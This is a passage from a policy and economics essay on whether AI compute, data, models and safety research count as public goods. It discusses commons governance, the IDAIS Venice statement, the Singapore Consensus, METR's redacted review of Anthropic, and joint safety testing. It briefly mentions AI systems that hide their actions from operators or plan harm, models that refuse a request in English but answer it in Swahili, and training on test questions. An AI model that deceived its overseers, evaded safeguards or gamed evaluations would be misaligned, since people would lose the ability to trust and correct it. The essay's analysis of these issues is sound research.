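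Self-government can also make data less open. Under the CARE principles for Indigenous data, a people has collective authority over data about it and may refuse outsiders access. An economist would call such data a club good. Garrido-Merchán still classifies it as a commons because the taxonomy is based on who makes the decisions, not on whether everyone has access.

Governments dominate the compute layer. The taxonomy's main examples are the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC, through which European states share supercomputers. EuroHPC fits the principle of nested organisation well, since national centres operate within an EU-level body. Both programmes pool machines, but administrators rather than users decide who is eligible and how much time each applicant gets. Garrido-Merchán therefore places them closer to public provision than to a full commons.

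Groups can also share the results of computing without sharing computers. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the model changes to a coordinator, who averages them into a common model. Several health ministries could train a tuberculosis model this way without any X-rays leaving their countries. They would govern the project themselves if they jointly chose what the model should learn and how to combine the changes, but not if they joined on the coordinator's terms. Sanctions are also crude, because the group can usually do little about a participant that sends corrupted changes except expel it.

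Ostrom's principles fit compute less well than they fit pastures, because she studied resources that it is hard to keep people from using. The owner of a data centre can meter every hour and cut off any user, so a community of users can govern it only as long as the owner agrees. Garrido-Merchán makes a similar point, and concludes that the ease of exclusion makes a compute commons both more necessary and harder to sustain.

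Computing also differs from a fishery in how overuse affects later supply. Overfishing this year leaves fewer fish to breed for next year, but computing time cannot be saved, so heavy use today takes little from tomorrow's supply. The users of a cluster have to manage a queue and, every few years, find the money for new machines. Ostrom's rules for sharing can help with the queue. Funding is harder, because the users of a public cluster are rarely the people who paid for it. Letting researchers alone set the rules gives the taxpayers who bought the chips no say, while leaving the rules to officials means that the cluster is not governed by its users.

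Downloading an open-weight model gives users no vote on its training data or its next version, so openness alone does not amount to self-government. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, came closer to a commons. BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers, built it, made decisions collectively and documented the work. They trained it on a public supercomputer, so in this case users' self-government depended on compute that a government provided.

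Garrido-Merchán concludes that a commons in only one layer is fragile. A community may share a model freely, but it cannot build a successor if a single company controls the chips and data behind the model. This argument about who holds power is plausible, but the further claim that projects spanning several layers last longer has little support, because the taxonomy contains no figures on how long projects survive. Garrido-Merchán also lists public AI programmes that span all five layers among the durable forms, but acknowledges elsewhere that such programmes have only partly achieved this.

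### The digital public goods label

Supporters of open technology also use the label "digital public good", which the Digital Public Goods Alliance gives to software, data, content and AI systems that meet nine requirements. Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and an Indian think tank started the alliance in 2019. The requirements include an open licence, relevance to the Sustainable Development Goals, respect for privacy and a design that avoids harm. Because they cover purpose and safety as well as openness, a freely available video game could meet the economist's definition of a public good but not qualify for the label.

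At the beginning of 2026, the alliance's registry held 241 certified products. Yet as of 2025, the alliance had identified no AI system that fully met the standard, and only a handful of applicants were close. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study commissioned by the Asian Development Bank, examined why.

AI systems are harder to certify than ordinary software. Their developers may have no right to publish the training data, which can include medical records or copyrighted text. An inspector cannot predict a model's behaviour by reading its code. Much of the harm depends on how people use a system after its release, when the developer may not know who is using it.

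The researchers reviewed the literature, held a workshop with 25 participants in New York in June 2025, interviewed 21 experts and surveyed 37 people in January and February 2026. They chose the interviewees for their expertise and recruited survey respondents by email and LinkedIn, so neither group is a random sample of experts. Two interviewees worked for the Asian Development Bank.

The interviewees disagreed about whether AI needs its own definition of a digital public good. Of the 20 whose answers the study reports, nine wanted a separate definition, four opposed one and seven preferred to add AI criteria to the existing definition. Survey respondents rated ten possible attributes from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for six of them, with separate averages for respondents from countries that rank higher and lower on an index of AI readiness.

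| Attribute | All | More AI-ready countries | Less AI-ready countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely accessible, without interference by third parties | 4.70 | 4.58 | 4.92 |
| Complies with privacy law and protects users' data | 4.62 | 4.50 | 4.85 |
| Does no harm | 4.62 | 4.58 | 4.69 |
| Benefits the public and the development goals | 4.59 | 4.54 | 4.69 |
| Open-source, at least to some extent | 4.38 | 4.46 | 4.23 |
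| Free of charge | 4.03 | 3.79 | 4.46 |

Stinckwich and colleagues emphasise the last row, where respondents from less AI-ready countries cared more about cost. Judging from the averages, there were only about 13 of these respondents, compared with 24 in the other group. If the two groups agreed, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one in 25 surveys, so finding one among ten attributes would not be very surprising. The finding is plausible because poorer institutions have less money for fees, but the survey adds little evidence for it.

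The study's main finding is that openness and public benefit are separate. Respondents' ratings fell into two clusters, one around public benefit and the other around access and transparency, and those who valued open-source release more tended to value public benefit less. With 37 respondents, a correlation weaker than about 0.3 could easily be chance, so the interviews are better evidence. An official from a developing country said AI would be useless to Cambodians if it did not work in Khmer. Others wanted training for local staff, or feared that people would use a shared system without helping to maintain it.

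The researchers conclude that openness is a matter of degree, that someone has to keep checking a system after its release, and that open models can deepen dependence where a country lacks compute and people who can evaluate them. They make ten recommendations. The one on compute begins with cost: training a single large language model can take $300 million to $400 million. Stinckwich and colleagues propose four measures:

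- new or larger public computing facilities, with an explicit duty to serve developing countries;
- money from development banks and donors to pay for computing time in low- and middle-income countries;
- priority for public-interest projects, under published eligibility rules and independent review;
- open standards and contracts that let users move their work elsewhere and keep control of their data and models.

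The study treats compute as something that developers of digital public goods need, not as a digital public good itself. Compute could not qualify as one, because the alliance certifies software, data, content and AI systems but not hardware. A government could therefore accept the whole recommendation and still regard compute as a private good it chooses to subsidise.

### Pooling by middle powers

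The same costs motivate a proposal for middle powers, countries with considerable wealth and expertise but no leading AI developer. These countries would pool energy, compute, data and talent to build shared models. One country might contribute cheap hydroelectric power, another a supercomputer, and others engineers or recordings of languages that commercial developers neglect.

Countries can save money by sharing the cost of training a model. If a model costs $400 million to train, ten countries could each pay $40 million and then run and adapt their own copies, which cost almost nothing to make. The partners would still have to decide whether to publish the model. Publishing it would let poorer countries use it too but would allow rich ones to free ride, whereas keeping it as a club good, available only to members, would give each country a reason to join.

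Switzerland has shown that public institutions in a small country can build an open AI model. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training methods and documentation of the data, which covered more than a thousand languages. Apertus came out of the Swiss AI Initiative, which according to the Public AI Network committed over ten million hours of chip time to models for science, education, health and other fields. Ten million hours is about six weeks of running 10,000 chips.

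Apertus gives a coalition a model to start from and a documented method to repeat. The Swiss team published much more than the weights, so engineers elsewhere can study how it prepared the data and change the training method. Apertus was well behind the strongest commercial models when it was released, but it is evidence that public bodies can train a useful open model. Because one country built it under its own institutions, it does not show that ten governments could agree on what to build, where to put the machines and whose language to improve first.

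### Capture and waste

Public ownership can reproduce the problems its supporters want to escape. A government that runs the main AI service could use it to spread propaganda, and officials could give computing time to favoured firms. Public programmes also buy their chips from the same few manufacturers as everyone else, so a policy meant to reduce concentration can enrich the most concentrated part of the industry. A subsidised agency may take years to notice that its machines stand idle, or that its model is worse than one anyone can download.

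Garrido-Merchán accepts part of this. A public computing pool that leaves all the decisions to a few people recreates the inequality it was supposed to remove. User control also has problems. Meetings and votes take time, few members may take part, and if voting power depends on how many digital tokens each member holds, the richest can take over.

Supporters reply that private provision also suffers from capture and waste. The Public AI Network cites Britain's privatised water companies, which it accuses of taking profits from money meant for repairs while sewage went into rivers. It adds that governments already waste large sums on outside contractors because they have lost their own technical staff, and that building public AI would train experts whom regulators could later hire. To guard against capture, the network relies on charters that protect a service's independence, limits on private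 funders' influence, and competition, since dissatisfied users could go back to a private provider.

The reply is stronger on capture than on waste, but even on capture it works best in countries with independent courts and regulators. Elsewhere, public ownership may give the government more power without giving the public any. Competition is a useful check on waste only if the public service has to earn its users. A free service can keep its users even if it costs far more than it is worth. The network does not compare public and private costs.

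A government that has guaranteed a service forever cannot easily close a bad one, which makes waste harder to correct. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend that funders make renewal depend on regular reports of whom a system reaches, what it costs and what harm it has done. A government could follow that advice and still keep part of its promise by ending funding for a failed model while leaving the model's data and code open for others to use.

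## The case that safety research and knowledge are the public good

A government that releases a model's code openly loses nothing when someone else uses it, and the same is true of a published method for making AI systems safer. Some scientists and policy specialists therefore argue that countries should provide AI safety together, whatever they decide about computers and training for poorer countries.

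### Why developers would do too little

A company that finds a way to detect when an AI system is hiding its actions from the people who run it can publish the method. Every other developer can then use it, and the company can still use it as well as before. If a developer abroad avoids a disaster because of it, people in many countries are safer, including those whose governments paid nothing. Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little safety because a company bears the whole cost but cannot capture all of the benefit.

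Some invented figures show how large the gap can be. The research costs $20 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The accident would do $100 billion of damage, but the company is worth $10 billion and cannot lose more than that. The research is then worth

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million to the world, and

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million to the company.

A company that looks only at its own finances will not spend the $20 million, because it would gain only about $10 million. If four rivals run the same risk and copy the method, the world gains $500 million, but the inventor's gain stays the same.

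The argument is stronger for some kinds of safety research than for others. Businesses want AI systems that follow instructions and keep customers' data private, so a developer can earn money by making its systems more reliable. The shortage should be worst in research on rare, very large accidents, because most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

### The Venice statement

In its first statement, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS, 2023) called AI safety a global public good that deserved public and private money, "with advances in safety shared widely". The scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion.

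The group's third meeting took place in Venice on 6–8 September 2024. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists among the participants the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and governance specialists such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warns that people could lose control of advanced AI or use it maliciously, with catastrophic results for all of humanity. It concludes that the world must recognise AI safety as a global public good because these risks are global.

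This argument is about an outcome. If a catastrophe would reach every country, every country benefits when it does not happen, and nobody can exclude a country from that benefit. It does not follow that any particular safety technique is a public good. Blomquist and colleagues add that step when they read the statement as treating safety protocols and verification methods as the good. In the statement, these are means of achieving safety.

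IDAIS proposed three such means:

- National authorities would register advanced models, report incidents to one another and agree on plans for emergencies.
- A developer whose model passed certain thresholds of capability would have to present a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the system is safe. Independent auditors would check it.
- Governments and philanthropists would pay for independent research on safety and verification through a series of global funds.

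Verification here means checking whether a developer, or another state, is telling the truth about safety. An auditor might inspect records, or a mechanism built into the chips might show how someone had used them. A state has little reason to slow its own AI programme for safety if it can't find out whether its rivals have done the same. IDAIS also suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards, which would work like the tariff in Nordhaus's climate model.

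Published copies of the statement differ on how large the research funds should be. One says they should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The version Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets a target of a third. Neither version explains how the scientists chose the amount, so the amount is better evidence of how serious they thought the shortage was than of its actual size.

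### The Manhattan Declaration

Two weeks after Venice, another group used the phrase differently. According to Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, 21 researchers and policy specialists signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 22 September, after a meeting at UN headquarters. Bengio and the social scientist Alondra Nelson sponsored it.

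The phrase "global public good" occurs once among its ten points, in a heading about "fostering AI as a global public good". Under that heading, the signatories commit to AI systems that benefit humanity, serve the Sustainable Development Goals and respect human rights, so they were applying the term to AI itself. Most AI systems do not fit the economist's definition, because a company can cut off a customer who stops paying. "Public good" here seems to mean something close to the general welfare.

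Blomquist and colleagues nevertheless read the declaration as saying that scientific knowledge is the public good. This reading has some support. The signatories call for a "shared global understanding" of AI's capabilities and risks, more international collaboration on safety research, and open science, particularly in work that matters for governance and safety. At least five of them, including both co-chairs, belonged to the UN Advisory Body, which called pooled scientific knowledge a public good in its own report that month. The reading fairly describes what the signatories wanted countries to do, but the declaration itself uses the term for something else.

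### The Singapore Consensus

By 2025 scientists had begun to discuss what the research should contain. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) followed on 8 May. A committee of eight scientists drafted the text and revised it after several rounds of comments. The contributors, all acting in a personal capacity, included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

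The contributors divided technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying that it does so. Control means monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong. The contributors left out policy research and warned that technical solutions are necessary for safety but not sufficient.

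Their argument for cooperation is more modest than the one from Venice. The contributors accept that companies and countries compete, and look for "areas of mutual interest", where a developer would gain from sharing results even with rivals. Their examples include risk thresholds, risk-management standards and some methods of verification. They compare these with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. A crash can scare passengers off both manufacturers' aircraft, and a serious AI accident might similarly damage every developer.

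If this is right, each company does better by publishing such results regardless of what the others do, so sharing them is not a prisoner's dilemma. The contributors observe that some safety advances give their owner hardly any competitive edge. Companies can therefore give these advances away easily, but they also have little commercial reason to produce them. The Singapore argument explains why companies might share safety research once it exists, but most of the case for publicly funding that research still stands.

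### Outcomes, knowledge and inputs

People use "AI safety" to mean three different kinds of good: the protection everyone wants, the knowledge that helps provide it, and the people and machines that produce that knowledge.

| | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can someone keep others from using it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from a worldwide catastrophe | No | No |
| A published safety method | No | No |
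| An unpublished safety method | No | Yes |
| A researcher's working day, or an hour on a chip | Yes | Yes |

Protection from a worldwide catastrophe is a global public good in the strict sense, but many other safety outcomes are not. Stopping a hospital's chatbot from leaking medical records mainly benefits that hospital's patients, not people in other countries. The Venice argument depends on risks that cross borders, so it is weaker for harms limited to a product's own users.

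Knowledge is never rivalrous, but its owner can keep it secret. Publication is what turns a safety method into a public good.

Blomquist and colleagues accept that computing power, research funding and specialised talent are rivalrous and excludable, although safety research needs all of them. A government may have good reason to pay for these inputs, because they produce knowledge that others can use. But if it pays for computing time and the researchers keep their results to themselves, it supplies a global public good only if those results make some widely used system safer.

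### When safety research also makes AI more powerful

The scientists in Venice asked states to cooperate on safety separately from their competition over AI capabilities. It is unclear whether states can do this. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox": many safety measures need advanced technical abilities, and work on them can make AI systems more capable. Their example is interpretability, research into how a model works internally, which may help engineers notice that a model is planning something harmful but may also help them build a more powerful one.

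A country that publishes such research could still use it, but it would lose whatever lead the research had given it and could strengthen its rivals. Publication could also increase the total danger. For example, a technique might cut each model's chance of a serious accident by a quarter, but also make powerful models so much easier to build that developers build twice as many. The expected number of accidents would then be 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 times what it was. If developers built only 10% more models, it would be 0.75 × 1.1 = 0.825 times what it was, and publication would make the world safer.

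The usual reply is that developers can share the parts of safety research that add little to capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues include in this group tools for detecting harmful content, shutdown mechanisms, access controls and incident response procedures. They consider other work to be closely tied to capabilities, including much research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and on supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check.

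Evaluation methods appear on both of their lists. A checklist for documenting tests reveals little, but an evaluation that needs sophisticated AI reasoning may have to use the abilities that worry its designers. Some fields therefore include both safety and capability work, and someone has to judge each case. Companies also have a motive to blur the distinction. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which a developer presents an advance in capability as safety work.

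For results that are too risky to publish in full, they suggest trusted intermediaries, or rules for disclosing the principle of a method but not its sensitive details. Trusted intermediaries create a club good, because only those they admit can use the knowledge. So the reply defends much of the case, but some of the most valuable safety research may never become a public good.

### When companies keep their findings

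A 2026 review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, showed how much a company may want to withhold. A small team spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems.

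METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. This matters for safety because faster progress would leave regulators and researchers less time to prepare. But the estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica, the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies.

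METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot use it to choose between these figures. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the loss greater, because other scientists might have read it differently.

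Anthropic's reason for withholding the material involves both the secrecy objection and the capabilities objection. The material was evidence about a risk, but it could also have helped rivals move faster. Keeping it secret might slow a dangerous race and would also protect Anthropic's commercial position. The company's explanation fits both motives, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

Companies do not always withhold this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier METR exercise on the risks inside their own organisations from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes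 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or redact their review and had redacted nothing. The amount withheld seems to depend on the subject, and evidence about the pace of progress is especially sensitive. But Anthropic had some control over what METR published in both months, since it could also redact non-public information from the November assessment.

Anthropic has offered a partial substitute. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had therefore begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR would publish its conclusions. Everyone can then use the conclusions, but only the company and its evaluators have the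 evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that publishing conclusions alone is not enough. Companies rarely share detailed information with competitors in private, for social and legal reasons, and attempts to set up private exchanges have proved very difficult. According to Cotra, rival companies therefore learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish, which usually lacks the detail an engineer would need to repeat the work. Publishing the evidence would also let independent scientists judge the quality of an evaluator's work and help set standards. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

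Blomquist and colleagues answer the objection that discoveries can be withheld by noting that researchers have usually published their papers and code openly, and that companies can only temporarily keep a discovery from influencing what others do. But a year's delay may be too long when developers release several new models in that time.

A better reply is that secrecy is part of the reason for public funding. Outsiders cannot use a finding that a company hides, so governments that want safety knowledge to be a public good have to pay for research on condition that it is published, or require companies to disclose what they find. A company that must give its results away may do less research. Public grants avoid that problem, but they don't give outside researchers access to a model that its developer keeps private. The Singapore Consensus proposes research on secure testing facilities,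 where outsiders could examine a model thoroughly without being able to steal it.

### Everyone's benefit and a few developers' duty

A handful of companies and states build the most advanced AI systems, and many people now hold them responsible for making those systems safe. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a global public good might weaken this accountability, because when a task belongs to everyone, each party can easily leave it to others. A developer could say it is waiting for international standards, and a government could say it is waiting for other governments.

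The economics of public goods does not excuse developers from responsibility for safety. Clean air is a public good, but that does not oblige a factory's neighbours to pay for its filters. Who benefits from a public good and who should pay for it are separate questions. A developer can have a duty not to endanger people while governments share the cost of research that no single developer would do.

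Climate negotiators wrote a similar distinction into the UN's climate convention as "common but differentiated responsibilities", after developing countries objected that emissions limits would hold back their growth. Blomquist and colleagues expect poorer countries to raise the same concern about AI safety rules. They also report a criticism from climate policy scholars that treating something as a global public good can lead to uniform duties for a problem that a few countries mostly caused.

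The Venice statement shows that safety can be called a public good without diluting responsibility for it. IDAIS wanted developers to prove to national authorities that their systems would not cross agreed limits, and left enforcement to states. States would also act together through the research funds, the emergency plans and an international body that could set verification standards, but developers would keep their own duty.

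Blomquist and colleagues would divide the work according to who must act for each safety measure to succeed. Negotiating a treaty wastes time if a company can carry out the measure by itself, but pressure on individual companies will not be enough if the measure works only when several countries adopt it. They also note that safety rules have often begun in one country. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant first led to improvements in the United States, which later contributed to international standards. A country could likewise adopt AI safety rules without waiting for the rest of the world, although a national rule may come too late for a danger that spreads across borders within days.

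The danger of dilution is mostly political, because politicians and companies may misuse the phrase even if economists do not. Advocates can reduce the risk by naming who has to do what, as the Venice participants did.

### What governments share now

Governments already produce some safety knowledge together. On 21 November 2024, government bodies from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

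Its members test AI models together to learn how to test them well. They held their first exercise in November 2024 and their second in February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Swahili, and a country that tests only in its own language would not notice.

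The third exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The network published the results in July 2025, when its members met in Vancouver. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) adds that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The aim of all three exercises was to refine best practices for testing, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a page from Britain's AI Security Institute.

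In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul. By then they had completed their first best practice document, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. Anyone can download the best practice document, so a regulator in a country that has never attended a meeting can use the same guidance as the members.

The cooperation has gaps. The United States belongs to the network but is not on the published lists of participants for the language and agent exercises. China, which has some of the world's leading developers, is not a member. Chinese experts joined a regional exercise that Singapore organised to test advanced models for failures in Asian languages and cultures, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. The network also focuses on how to find faults, which is only part of the research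 that the Singapore contributors called for. A regulator who downloads the guidance still needs engineers who understand it, a model to examine and computing time to run the tests.

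## Which parts pass the economic test, and how safety research compares

Sceptics argue that compute is not a global public good. Ten regulators can read the same testing guidance at once, but when one team uses a chip for an hour, no other team can have that hour, and the chip's owner can turn anyone away. Compute is therefore a private good, and poor countries have little of it because they cannot afford more, not because of free riding. On this view, a rich country that pays for a poor country's compute is giving aid and must justify it by need or fairness.

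*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reached the same view of compute while studying a different question, how governments could control AI development. It concluded that chips offer an unusually good way to do this because officials can detect, count and withhold them. Chips are therefore excludable, and governments can use export controls to restrict who gets them. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control, since people can copy them easily and one person's use leaves no less for others.

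### Aid and public goods

*Official Development Assistance, Global Public Goods, and Implications for Climate Finance* (Kenny 2020) distinguishes aid from global public goods, which donors often conflate. Spending counts as aid if its main objective is the welfare of developing countries. It supplies a global public good if the result is non-rivalrous and non-excludable, whoever benefits most. Cash for poor households is aid but supplies a private good. Defence against a planet-destroying asteroid is a global public good but not aid, because it protects rich and poor countries alike. A published recipe for a cheap malaria vaccine is both, because malaria mainly affects poor tropical countries.

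AI spending can be sorted in the same way. Paying for a ministry's chips resembles the cash. A published method for keeping AI systems under human control resembles the asteroid defence, and a published method for finding faults that appear only in Khmer or Swahili resembles the vaccine recipe. Spending can therefore be both aid and a global public good. Compute is not a public good because it is rivalrous and excludable, which would be equally true if rich countries received it.

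Kaul, Conceição and colleagues (2024) explain why the distinction matters for budgets in *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, a chapter first published in 2003. Governments try to ensure an adequate supply of public goods, which economists call allocation, and move money to people who have less, which economists call distribution. Aid is the international form of distribution. Kaul and colleagues reported an estimate that 30 per cent of aid, about $16 billion a year, was going to global public goods instead. They feared that poor countries' own priorities would suffer, and that aid would be diverted from developing countries because they are not always the countries that matter most for providing a global public good. The second worry applies well to AI safety, because many leading developers are in rich countries.

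*International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (Jayaraman and Kanbur, 1999) also treats contributing to an international public good and transferring money directly as separate instruments. In its model, the best mix for a self-interested donor typically depends on how contributions to the good combine.

Donors have not kept public goods separate from aid. Arce and Sandler (2021, first published in 2002) observed that donors were coming to see public goods as an integral part of aid. Devpolicy's *Public enemies* (2017) argues that the term "global public good" implies benefits for everyone, but that aid policy often uses it in a partial and self-serving way.

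Kenny favours a test that Kaul proposed for mixed cases, under which aid may pay for a project with global benefits if the benefits inside the recipient country alone would justify the cost. A $5 million computing grant that brings benefits of $7 million to the recipient and $1 million to other countries would pass. If those benefits were $3 million and $20 million instead, the grant would still be well worth making, but the money should come from a budget for global public goods.

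There is a serious case for providing compute even if it is treated as aid. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They appeal to human rights, the duty to help others, the luck of where a person is born, the knowledge humanity has built up together, and injustice in the world economy. None of these arguments requires compute to be a public good. They acknowledge that their argument from human rights has limits. It is strongest where people lack food, health care or schooling, and many ordinary uses of AI may not yet be necessary to secure those things.

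An entitlement to benefit from AI also doesn't imply an entitlement to chips, since a free diagnostic service might satisfy it better. If compute is given as aid, it has to compete with other aid. Kenny describes how advocates of cash transfers ask whether a programme does more good than giving the same money to poor people. The hypothetical health ministry's tuberculosis project might pass that test because it could find sick people whom nobody now diagnoses, but a half-idle national cluster probably would not.

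### A thousand chips and one file

Imagine a public cluster of 1,000 chips. Ten research teams apply, and each needs 200 chips for 30 days. The managers can admit five teams and make the other five wait a month, or they can give every team 100 chips, in which case every job takes about 60 days. The ten jobs need

10 × 200 × 24 × 30 = 1,440,000 chip-hours,

and the cluster supplies only 720,000 in 30 days. Whatever rule the managers choose, an eleventh team makes somebody wait longer.

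When anyone can download a trained model, one person's copy does not leave less for others. The larger version of Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The ten-thousandth person to download it gets the same file as the first. Someone has to pay for the downloads, but the developer does not have to train the model again and cannot take back the copies.

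Running the model brings the rivalry back. Suppose that an average user keeps a chip busy for one-fiftieth of the time. Ten users need a fifth of a chip, so one chip serves them comfortably. Ten thousand users need 200 chips, as many as one of the teams that applied to the cluster. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill for a year is

200 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $3.5 million,

or about $350 per user. Small models cost far less to run, and one that reads X-rays might need only a clinic's own computer. But a computer that is busy with one patient's image still cannot work at full speed on another's.

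Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, describes large general-purpose models and the compute for training them as "rival in production, non-rival in inference", where inference means running a trained model. The parameters are non-rival in inference, but the chips that run them are rival. Stinckwich and colleagues give more weight to the cost of running models, arguing that open-source AI cannot deliver on its promise without public infrastructure for inference and for post-training, the further training that adapts a model after its main training.

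*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) calls language models "quasi-public goods", meaning they are non-rivalrous until they become congested. Its theoretical measure of non-rivalry is capacity divided by the sum of capacity and users. A service with capacity for 1,000 users scores 0.8 when it has 250 users and 0.2 when it has 4,000.

They then rated five families of models for non-rivalry, non-excludability and net benefits to outsiders, and averaged the three ratings. Meta's downloadable Llama came first with 0.767. Qwen, which is also downloadable, got only 0.30 for non-rivalry, while Claude, a closed model, got 0.98. Qwen's low rating makes little sense for a file, because one person's use of a copy doesn't limit anyone else's. If the rating were 1.00, Qwen's average would rise from 0.633 to 0.867 and it would overtake Llama, so the ranking depends on whether one rates the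 file or the service that runs it.

Spending more does not quickly end the scarcity of chips. Sastry and colleagues describe the supply chain as highly inelastic, so output responds little to higher prices, and a few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If factories already sell all the chips they can make, a government that buys 1,000 leaves 1,000 fewer for other buyers, which might include hospitals or safety laboratories.

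### The components one by one

The two tests give different answers for the various things that capacity and safety programmes pay for.

| Component | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the provider keep others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute time | Yes: two large jobs cannot both have the whole chip | Yes: the owner can close an account | Private |
| Electricity | Yes: a customer uses up each unit | Yes: the supplier can disconnect a customer | Private |
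| Trained staff | Yes: an engineer's day goes to one employer | Yes: a contract decides who gets it | Private |
| A regulator's working hours | Yes: inspecting one product delays the next | Yes: the agency can decline a case | Private, though the resulting safety may be public |
| Curated data | No for copying; yes for the labour of upkeep | Yes, until the owner releases it openly | Club, then public after open release |
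| Open-weight models | No for the file; yes for the chips that run it | Not in practice, once people have copies | Public (the file only) |
| Training materials | No for a recorded course; yes for a tutor's time | Yes, until publication | Public once published |
| Model laws (templates for legislators) | No: any parliament can adapt the text | Not once someone publishes them | Public |
| Test suites | No, unless developers train on the questions | Yes, if the testers keep them secret | Public or club |
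| Incident reports | No: every reader can learn from one accident | Yes, if only members receive them | Public or club |
| Published safety research | No | No | Public |
| Unpublished safety research | No | Yes: the owner can keep it secret | Club, sometimes with one member |

Compute, electricity, staff and inspectors' hours are rival and excludable, and a programme has to keep paying for them. Every other item in the table is information, which is non-rival. Whether it becomes a public good depends mostly on whether its owner releases it.

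Information also needs upkeep. Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but as Garrido-Merchán points out, people have to remove duplicates, document the contents, host the files and defend the licence. Their time is rivalrous, so if a donor pays only for the first version, a useful public good may decay.

Test suites are also vulnerable to what Garrido-Merchán describes as contamination. If developers train a model on the questions, it may score well whether or not it is safe, and the suite loses its value for everyone. Publishing a suite makes it a public good but also makes contamination easier. Testing bodies can reduce the risk by publishing their methods and some sample questions and sharing the rest only among themselves, which makes the rest a club good.

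Not every public good in the table is global. Anyone can copy an openly licensed set of Khmer recordings, but it mainly helps people who speak Khmer. A template law is most useful where courts and regulators work in similar ways. A method for detecting dangerous behaviour in widely used models is more plausibly global, because those models are used almost everywhere.

### Benefits that "multiply with use"

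In a table in their 2025 paper, Blomquist and colleagues say the benefits of development infrastructure "multiply with use", and offer this as evidence that it is non-rivalrous. But they concede in the text that compute and talent are rivalrous and excludable, and that institutional capacity may be too.

A resource can become more useful as more people use it and still be rivalrous. Each new telephone subscriber gives the others one more person to call, but the exchange can still run out of lines. Likewise, five teams on the imaginary cluster might share software that saves each a week's work. A sixth team would bring more software, but the managers could admit it only by removing another team or slowing everyone down. The phrase "multiply with use" therefore fits the shared software and know-how, but it does not show that the chips are non-rivalrous.

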